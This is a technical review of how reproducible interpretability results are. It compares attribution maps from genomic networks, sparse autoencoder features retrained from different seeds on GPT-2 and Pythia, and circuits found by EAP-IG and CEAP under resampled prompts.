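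The methods were in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions for many randomly altered copies of the input. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position affects the network's predictions at every other position. Zhou and colleagues averaged these effects to get one score per position.

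The average rank correlation over all positions was highest for in silico mutagenesis and LIME, at 0.373, and lowest for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, at −0.021. When only the 20 highest-scoring positions from each method were compared, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients overlapped most, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.494.

The rank correlations make the disagreement look worse than it may be. Suppose two methods agree perfectly about which tenth of the positions matters, but order the positions at random within that tenth and within the rest. If p is the share of important positions, their expected rank correlation is

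$$3p(1-p) = 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

A Jaccard similarity below 0.4 is compatible with full agreement about the location of a motif. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.494, which means they shared about two-thirds of their top positions. For example, two lists of 20 that share 13 positions have a Jaccard similarity of 13/27, or 0.48. Zhou and colleagues misread 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. The other pairs agreed less, so there is still a lot of disagreement to explain.

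Some disagreement between attribution methods is legitimate. The categorical Jacobian describes how positions depend on one another, not how they affect predicted binding. Deletion and integrated gradients gave different but correct maps of the capped model with motifs A and B. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most disagreement to how methods measure an effect, not to their quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use comparable baselines and have run for long enough to be precise. A researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks.

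### Deletion, insertion and the true binding sites

When attribution methods disagree, a faithfulness test can show which of them better describes the network. In the deletion test, Zhou and colleagues masked positions in order, starting with those the method ranked highest, and recorded the predicted probability of binding. The faster the probability falls, the better the ranking. The insertion test starts from a fully masked sequence and restores the positions in the same order, so a faster rise is better. Zhou and colleagues summarised each test by the area under the probability curve.

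For CTCF on Nucleotide Transformer v3, in silico mutagenesis produced the fastest fall, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian produced the slowest falls, even though DeepLIFT shared many top positions with integrated gradients. Across the five factors, integrated gradients generally had the best scores in both tests, but scores varied widely between sequences.

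For SP1 and TBP, the deletion scores of all five methods were close to 1, the worst possible value, so the predicted probability must have stayed high until most of the sequence was masked. The network may have relied on overall letter composition, which remains visible in the unmasked part. Or it may respond strangely to masked DNA, in which case no method could score well. Masking positions in random order would give a baseline for judging these scores, a comparison that Zhou and colleagues recommend in their guidelines.

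They also compared the maps with known binding sites. For each sequence, they took the motif-length stretch with the highest total attribution and measured its overlap with the true site. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF with every method, and mostly 0.2 to 0.4 for MAX and GATA1. For SP1 and TBP it was close to zero, even though the network classified 87% of the SP1 test sequences and 85% of the TBP ones correctly.

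The training data may have contributed to this. Zhou and colleagues matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length, but they do not mention matching them by base composition. A network could therefore predict SP1 binding well by recognising DNA rich in G and C. If it did, a map that misses the SP1 site could still be faithful to the network, and trying a sixth attribution method would not help.

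### Which effect is larger?

The three studies cannot be used to separate these two effects, because they measure different things. A relative standard deviation of 0.4 across runs cannot be converted into a rank correlation between methods, nor can a rank correlation of 0.4 be converted into a relative standard deviation. Random changes of 40% hardly affect the order of the inputs if their true importance ranges from 1 to 10,000, but scramble it if all the inputs are about equally important.

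One study puts both effects on the same scale. In *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) trained a network from four random starts to predict chromatin accessibility in 81 cell types. They compared in silico mutagenesis with a shortcut that estimates the effect of replacing an A with a C by subtracting the gradient for A from the gradient for C.

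| Maps compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Mutagenesis and shortcut, same network | 0.70 |
| Mutagenesis, two random starts | 0.58 |
| Shortcut, two random starts | 0.52 |

Here retraining changed the maps more than switching methods did. However, the shortcut is designed to approximate mutagenesis, so these two methods should differ much less than, say, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. Even so, in a version of the network that used ReLU activations throughout, the correlation between the two methods fell to 0.61, almost as low as the correlation between random starts, although the predictions were no worse.

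Networks that are less sensitive to retraining can be more sensitive to the choice of attribution method. Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, trained networks to recognise RNA that codes for a protein, with five training runs of each type. For networks trained only to classify, the median correlation between mutagenesis maps from different runs was 0.31 or 0.53, depending on the architecture. For networks that also learned to write out the protein, it was 0.90 or 0.86. But gradient-based approximations matched mutagenesis much less well on the protein-writing networks than on the classification-only ones. The protein-writing networks were also more accurate, so this is not a comparison between equally accurate types of network.

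The two effects also interact, so two methods that agree on one training run may disagree on the next. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 20 networks on news articles and 100 on each of three tables of measurements, varying only the starting weights. They used the same distance measures to compare explanations across retrained networks and across methods, but did not compare the sizes of the two effects. For each network, they ranked ten pairs of methods by how many of their top features differed. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only about 0.65, and even this leaves out the correlations that were not statistically significant.

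Retraining and the choice of method can each change an explanation considerably, and neither always has the larger effect. To compare them for a given task, a researcher could train ten networks, apply five methods to each, and compare the 50 resulting maps of a sequence using one similarity measure. The average similarity between networks for a fixed method would show the effect of retraining, and the average between methods for a fixed network would show the effect of the method. Zhou and colleagues already have the methods and the test sequences, so they would only need to repeat the last stage of training from several seeds.

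## Sparse autoencoders retrained on the same language model

Retraining a genomic network can change its mechanism as well as its attribution map. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a cleaner test because researchers can retrain the SAE without changing the language model, so any change in the features comes from the SAE.

### How an SAE learns its features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation vector h for every token. In GPT-2, a small model that many interpretability researchers use, h has 768 numbers. An SAE computes the feature strengths z from h, then an approximation of h from the strengths:

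$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero and lets none be negative. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second, called the L1 penalty, pushes strengths towards zero. In this standard design, σ is a ReLU. The TopK design has no L1 penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero.

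In an early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that standard SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different seeds learned similar features. They also trained "end-to-end" SAEs, which had to preserve the language model's final predictions when the SAE's output replaced the activations, but did not have to reconstruct the activations themselves. The features of these SAEs differed considerably between seeds, which suggests that many sets of features can lead to the same predictions. When they also penalised changes to the activations in later layers, the features were again similar across seeds.

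### Matching features between two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no meaningful order, and shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes. Feature 12 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 12 in another, so researchers have to work out which features correspond before comparing two SAEs.

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine. It pairs features even when they are not similar, so researchers also need a minimum cosine for a real match, commonly 0.7.

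A cosine of 0.7 is a stricter threshold than the corresponding angle of about 45 degrees might suggest. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.04 away from zero, and even the best match for a feature among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15.

### Nine SAEs on Pythia 160M

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on activations from Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The activations were the output of the model's sixth MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed.

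The researchers matched the features twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their rows in the encoder matrix. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. Most features had either a close counterpart or a poor one.

They then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore be much more likely than others to appear in a new SAE. As the number of SAEs increased, the share of features found in only one fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

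For Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Dictionary size, rather than the size of the language model, could explain the low overlap, because larger dictionaries also shared a smaller fraction of their features on Pythia. Raising k also lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs.

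### Readable features that appear only once

Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each feature, then scored the explanation by how well it distinguished texts that activated the feature from texts that did not. Features found in more of the SAEs scored higher on average, but many found in only one also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its paired feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, but it shows that a researcher with a single SAE can miss features that are easy to interpret.

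However, a good explanation does not prove that the language model learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models cannot predict text, yet in many settings the explanations of their features scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

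The structure in the random models probably comes from the text itself. A random network still gives the word "lion" a recognisable activation, so an SAE can find a feature for "lion" in it. Heap and colleagues found that the features of random models mostly responded to one or a few distinct tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens.

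Retraining the SAE reveals a difference between the trained and random models that explanation scores don't show. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Many of the random copy's features had good explanations, but few of its features recurred reliably from seed to seed, while a large share of the trained model's features did.

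### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k set to 64. They took one SAE as a reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature counted as present if another SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. If feature i was present in X_i of the others, its estimated chance of reappearing was

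$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs (at least 91 of 95) and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% (at most four). One of their tables gives 52% stable and 10% unstable features for this setting, and another gives 45% and 8%.

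Unstable features often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Div", while stable features more often responded to phrases and constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could sort explanations into the two groups with 88% accuracy when given labelled examples but not the meaning of the labels.

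To find out how much the unstable features mattered, the researchers set the strengths of randomly chosen features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. In both tests, removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable ones.

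They removed more unstable features than stable ones because unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. Four unstable features together are active more often than one stable feature (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%), so rarity does not explain the result. But the tests averaged over ordinary text, so a feature that is vital in a few unusual passages would barely affect the average.

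### Why 42% and 0.75 do not conflict

Both figures estimate the chance that a feature in one SAE has a counterpart in another, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream (the running total passed between layers) at layer 7 |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
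| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Matching | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Best match, decoder only |
| Average share with a counterpart | 42% | 75% |

The smaller dictionary probably contributed to Gerasimov and colleagues' higher figure, though their shorter training probably lowered it. Allowing several features to share the same best match made little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues matched almost the same features when they switched to the Hungarian algorithm, and Paulo and Belrose found the same when they made the opposite switch. Requiring the encoder to match as well can only lower the figure, but neither paper measures this effect separately.

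Differences in language model and dictionary size don't explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia 160M, and at layer 7, 57% of the features were stable. Each of these reappeared at least 95% of the time, so the average for all features was at least 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%, which is still well above 42%. The rest of the gap could come from the activations used, the value of k, the training text or the encoder requirement. Applying both matching rules to one set of SAEs would show how much the rules contribute.

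*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by reporting three measures: the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine is above 0.7, and the share that pass a stricter test on both encoder and decoder. An average cosine is easily mistaken for a share. An average of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a best cosine of 0.8, in which case all of them pass the 0.7 cut-off, or that 80% of the features match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of 0, in which case only 80% pass.

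### The same plane with different features

Two SAEs can also disagree about every feature and still describe the same part of activation space. Suppose that one run learns three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a second run learns the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | (1, 0) | (−1/2, √3/2) | (−1/2, −√3/2) |
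| Second run | (1/2, √3/2) | (−1, 0) | (1/2, −√3/2) |

Each feature from the first run is 60 degrees away from two features in the second run (cosine 0.5) and points in the opposite direction to the third (cosine −1). No pair reaches the 0.7 cut-off for a match, so the measured overlap is 0%.

Yet both runs cover the same plane, and either can reconstruct any vector in it with at most two active features. To reconstruct (1, 0), the first run uses its feature 1 at strength 1, while the second adds its features 1 and 3, each at strength 1. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has zero error either way, so its training loss is the same for both dictionaries. An L1 penalty could make the losses differ, because the strengths add up to 1 in the first run and 2 in the second. If the activations cluster around the first run's directions, its dictionary has the lower loss. This may partly explain why SAEs with an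 L1 penalty shared more features on GPT-2.

The overlap in this example also depends on the matching rule. Some measures, including those in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, ignore the sign of the cosine. They would match each feature in the first run to its exact opposite in the second with a similarity of 1, giving an overlap of 100%. But feature strengths cannot be negative, so a feature and its opposite do not respond to the same activations.

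Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same ambiguity in GPT-2. By a measure that gives less weight to little-used dimensions, the directions of the unstable features filled 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, while those of an equal number of stable features filled about 80%. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one SAE also closely matched those in the others, although the individual features did not recur.

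These subspaces have roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Any two subspaces that large must overlap a good deal in a 768-dimensional space, so overlap alone would be weak evidence that the SAEs agree. The dimensions from one SAE also fitted another SAE's unstable features about as well as its own, which is more informative.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with known true features. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always found the 80 general features, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that ambiguity within a shared subspace can produce unstable features, though they acknowledge it does not prove that every unstable feature in a real language model arises this way.

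In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that on Pythia 70M, features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear after retraining. They had expected the opposite from this kind of geometry, that crowded features would be unstable and isolated ones would recur.

Crowding could produce false matches. If a plane held six features 60 degrees apart, each would be within 30 degrees of some feature in the second run, however that run was rotated. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most of the matches were real. Both this finding and the subspace explanation can be true, because the check covered stable features while the explanation is about unstable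 ones, and because a feature can be far from its neighbours and still lie in a subspace of 450 dimensions.

### Design, sparsity and training time

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
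|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. In most of these comparisons, the more consistent SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU partly avoided this trade-off. It explained as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and had about a third as many unstable features, but it used more active features per token.

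This ranking of designs may not hold elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found that TopK SAEs were among the most consistent designs on Pythia 160M and that standard SAEs were less consistent. It used a different measure, the average absolute cosine similarity over all matched features. Many features of the standard SAEs were rarely active, which lowered their average.

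Raising k too far can eliminate nearly all consistency between SAEs. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three values of k. After 1 billion tokens, about 64% of features had a match in both other SAEs at k = 64, and about 56% did at k = 128, but hardly any did at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were almost never active, and only about 16% of the active ones were stable.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8%. In their experiments, dictionary size had a less regular effect than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

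Rare features are harder to reproduce. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent features. But once Lim and colleagues excluded features that were almost never active, frequency predicted stability only weakly, with an AUC of 0.61 for separating stable from unstable features, compared with 0.82 for crowding.

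### Pooling features and constraining dictionaries

With genomic networks, researchers can average attribution maps position by position. SAE features have no common positions, so Gadgil, Lin and Lee average the SAEs' reconstructions instead in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). This is equivalent to placing all the dictionaries side by side and dividing the feature strengths by the number of SAEs. Eight SAEs with 16,384 features each would give a dictionary of 131,072 features, many of them near-duplicates. To reduce the duplication, Gadgil and colleagues also tried training each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, so the SAEs must be trained and run one after another. They report that ensembles can be more consistent and reconstruct activations better than a single SAE with the same total number of features.

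Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features of several SAEs without enlarging the dictionary. They remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 features that recur most often and train the resulting SAE briefly. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK SAE and reconstructed the activations about as well. Its features were easier to explain (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of how well its features isolate particular concepts. One drawback is that the method requires training several SAEs. It also discards rare features by design, including any that are interpretable. Some of the selected features became less reproducible again during the brief final training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

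Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Archetypal SAE*, limiting where features can point. They require each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with a small allowance for deviation. Using every activation vector would take too much computation, so they first condense the data into 32,000 cluster centres. On DINOv2, an image-processing network, the average cosine between matched features was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE, and the reconstruction was almost as good. Archetypal SAEs also recovered known objects from artificial collages more accurately, at about 94% against 81% for TopK.

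In the published pseudocode, each feature starts at one of the cluster centres instead of at random. If all the runs used the same centres, they began with the same dictionary, which alone would produce some agreement. Comparing them with runs that each use new cluster centres would show how much agreement comes from the shared start. Fel and colleagues tested only image networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they could not get competitive reconstructions.

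Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct each activation from only its first ℓ features, with ℓ drawn at random:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\,\lVert h - W_{dec}\,\Lambda_\ell\, z\rVert^2$$

Here Λ_ℓ sets every strength after the first ℓ to zero. Almost every reconstruction uses the early features and few use the last ones, so the most useful features tend to move to the front. On artificial data with 100 known features, the average cosine between learned and true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE.

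The gains were smaller on Google's language model Gemma-2 2B. Wang and colleagues compared their ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which also train on leading groups of features but use only a few group sizes. The ordered SAEs were more consistent in their feature order and leading features. Over the full dictionary of 4,096 features, however, they were less consistent than the Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

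Lim and colleagues leave the SAE unchanged and predict which of its features would survive retraining. Their classifier uses six properties of each feature, including crowding and average strength, all measured on a single SAE. On Pythia 70M it separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.869, and the same trained classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its AUC was 0.414, worse than guessing, but rescaling the six properties for that model raised it to 0.772. Researchers could use such a classifier to decide which features to study first, but someone still has to train several SAEs to get the labels it learns from.

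### An SAE with fifteen features

Much smaller dictionaries can be very consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a TopK SAE with only 15 features to classify the steps that language models take when they reason through a problem. They trained it on activations averaged over each sentence of a model's written reasoning. For one model with 7 billion parameters, they trained the SAE from five seeds and compared all ten pairs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, and the average cosine similarity was 0.886.

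They contrast this with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B. The two cases differ in many ways, including the use of whole sentences, which removes most of the detail about individual words. With so few features, each one has to cover a broad and common pattern, so there are fewer good sets of features for training to find. Having few features also limits detail. Fifteen may be enough to distinguish broad types of reasoning step, but they could not include one for country names in court citations.

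### Should SAEs have to be consistent?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their SAEs are. If every new SAE has a different dictionary, researchers cannot easily replicate each other's findings about individual features, and they have to interpret thousands of features again for each SAE. Consistency is also useful when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders have few other ways to check its features.

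They also argue that high consistency is achievable. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M had an average matched cosine of 0.80, though this was close to a best case because they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each design. Matched features with higher cosines also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

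Their theoretical argument adapts a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose that a TopK SAE reconstructs its data perfectly, the data are varied enough, and any two different combinations of at most k features give different activation vectors. Then any other SAE that meets these conditions must have the same features, apart from their order and scaling. The rotated plane shows how the last condition can fail. The three directions in the first run add up to zero, so adding features 1 and 2 gives the same vector as feature 3 with a strength of −1 (the theorem allows negative strengths). Real SAEs also don't reconstruct their data perfectly. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 left about 10% of the variation unexplained.

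Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from inconsistency that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the language model uses. On this view, a feature that reliably detects legal citations is useful even if another SAE trained on the same model lacks it. Researchers can test the feature on the language model itself, for instance by strengthening it and observing what the model writes.

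Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80 true features. The true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with their closest matches in an SAE, but the average between two SAEs was only 0.77. Because each SAE had more features than it needed, it could represent the same true feature in slightly different ways. Two SAEs can therefore disagree even when both are largely correct.

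Song and colleagues answer that stability makes a useful decomposition more useful, and that claims about causes or safety need measured stability. How much consistency matters depends on the claim. A researcher can show that one direction affects the model's output by changing the activations along it, and retraining the SAE adds little to that evidence. Some researchers hope for much more, such as a complete list of features that would let them verify that a model never lies. A dictionary missing many features cannot support that claim, even if each feature it contains works well.

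As with attribution maps, consistency can't be the only standard for SAEs. In the comparison on GPT-2, the standard SAE with the L1 penalty had the most stable features but explained the least variance.

Song and colleagues list agreement between subspaces as one alternative to measuring matches between individual features. In the rotated-plane example, a researcher who reported the plane instead of the three directions would get the same answer from both runs. But a plane is harder to name than a feature, and readable features are a large part of why researchers train SAEs.

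## Circuits searched for repeatedly in one language model

Like retraining an SAE, repeating a circuit search with new example prompts leaves the language model unchanged. If the search finds a different circuit, that may still be because the model handles the new kind of prompt differently.

### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a widely used method for finding circuits. It divides the model into attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs. An edge carries the output of one of these parts to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The search has four steps:

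1. Write pairs of prompts that call for different answers. The clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". A metric M measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer, for example the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is".
2. Score every edge by estimating how much M would fall if that edge alone carried its activation from the corrupted prompt.
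3. Average the scores over all the pairs and keep a chosen number of edges, favouring those with large absolute scores. Then remove any edges that no longer connect to the rest.
4. Test the circuit's faithfulness by running the model on the clean prompts with corrupted activations on every edge outside the circuit.

Measuring each edge's effect directly would take a separate run per edge, so step 2 uses gradients. For an edge from part u to part v, the score is

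$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and L is −M. The method averages the gradient with respect to v's input over m blends of the two prompts, and Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. An older method, EAP, uses only the gradient at the clean prompt, so it can miss an important edge if the output has saturated there, as in the capped model with motifs A and B.

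Faithfulness compares the circuit's metric m_c with the full model's metric on clean prompts, b, and on corrupted prompts, b′:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_c - b'}{b - b'}$$

If the full model scores 0.6 on clean prompts and −0.4 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 0.5 has a faithfulness of 0.9. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of its edges. They warned against judging a circuit by its overlap with a known one. Circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with known circuits, but the EAP circuits were less faithful on many tasks.

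### A hundred searches on resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and on two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, using three standard tasks:

- **Indirect object:** Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name Mary.
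- **Subject-verb agreement:** the model has to choose a verb that fits a singular or plural noun.
- **Greater-than:** given the year a war began, the model has to complete the year it ended with a later one.

They varied the prompts in three ways. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the edges of two circuits. The paraphrasing test did not include the subject-verb agreement task, so the last column averages only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests share.

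| What changed | All reported combinations | Five shared combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The bootstrap changed the circuits most, which is odd because bootstrap samples should, in theory, vary about as much as new datasets of the same size. The two tests therefore probably differed in something else, such as the size or content of the datasets. The circuit error, the share of prompts where the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, supports this. For Llama on the indirect-object task, it was 0.66 in the bootstrap test and 0.15 with new datasets.

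A circuit could also be stable without being faithful to the full model. On subject-verb agreement, the search found the same circuit in GPT-2 small every time, with an error of 0.08. The Llama circuits were fairly stable too, with an average similarity of 0.66 to 0.69 under the bootstrap, but they disagreed with the full model on 75 to 80% of prompts.

Changing the search settings could matter even more than changing the prompts. On the greater-than task, two EAP-IG circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, a Jaccard similarity of 0.086. Their errors were almost equal, at 0.19 and 0.20. The searches differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what replaced the activations outside the circuit. Some of the low similarity comes from the difference in size, since the similarity would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained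 all ten edges of the smaller one.

Méloux and colleagues ran 330 searches on GPT-2 small, varying several choices at once. Together, the searches selected only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of those 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%. The circuits therefore fell within the same small region of the model, but most of the edges in that region appeared in some circuits and not others.

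Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average similarity is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations they report, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this standard. They add that instability is compatible with a model having several valid circuits for one task, but does not prove it.

### CEAP and the noise in the scores

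A search can go wrong both in scoring the edges and in choosing the cutoff. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with exact scores obtained by replacing each edge's activation. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half the mean for exact scores and often larger than the mean for EAP's estimates.

The variation in exact scores is real, because the same edge matters more for some prompts than for others. If the approximation errors were independent of this variation and the two methods had the same means, this variation would account for about a quarter of the variance in EAP's scores (0.5² out of 1²). This is only a rough guide, because EAP's means were lower than the exact ones, which inflates the ratio, and the comparison did not include EAP-IG.

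Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. When an edge's score has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a typical error of about 3%. But an edge just above the cut-off can still fall below it in the next sample. A model with tens of thousands of edges may have many near the cut-off, so a small change in the scores can cause a larger change in the circuit.

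Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to reduce the noise with a better score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, then adds up the results:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a} \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

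Here x^k is the input after k of K equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and a^k is the activation at that point. An example adapted from their proof shows why this matters. Two edges contribute separately to the output, and the input moves in three steps:

| | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | EAP-IG score | CEAP score | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
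| Edge 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Edge 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge 1 changes most while the gradient is zero. EAP-IG doesn't account for this timing and ranks edge 1 first, although edge 2 has the larger effect. CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their contributions simply add up, but edges in a real model also interact.

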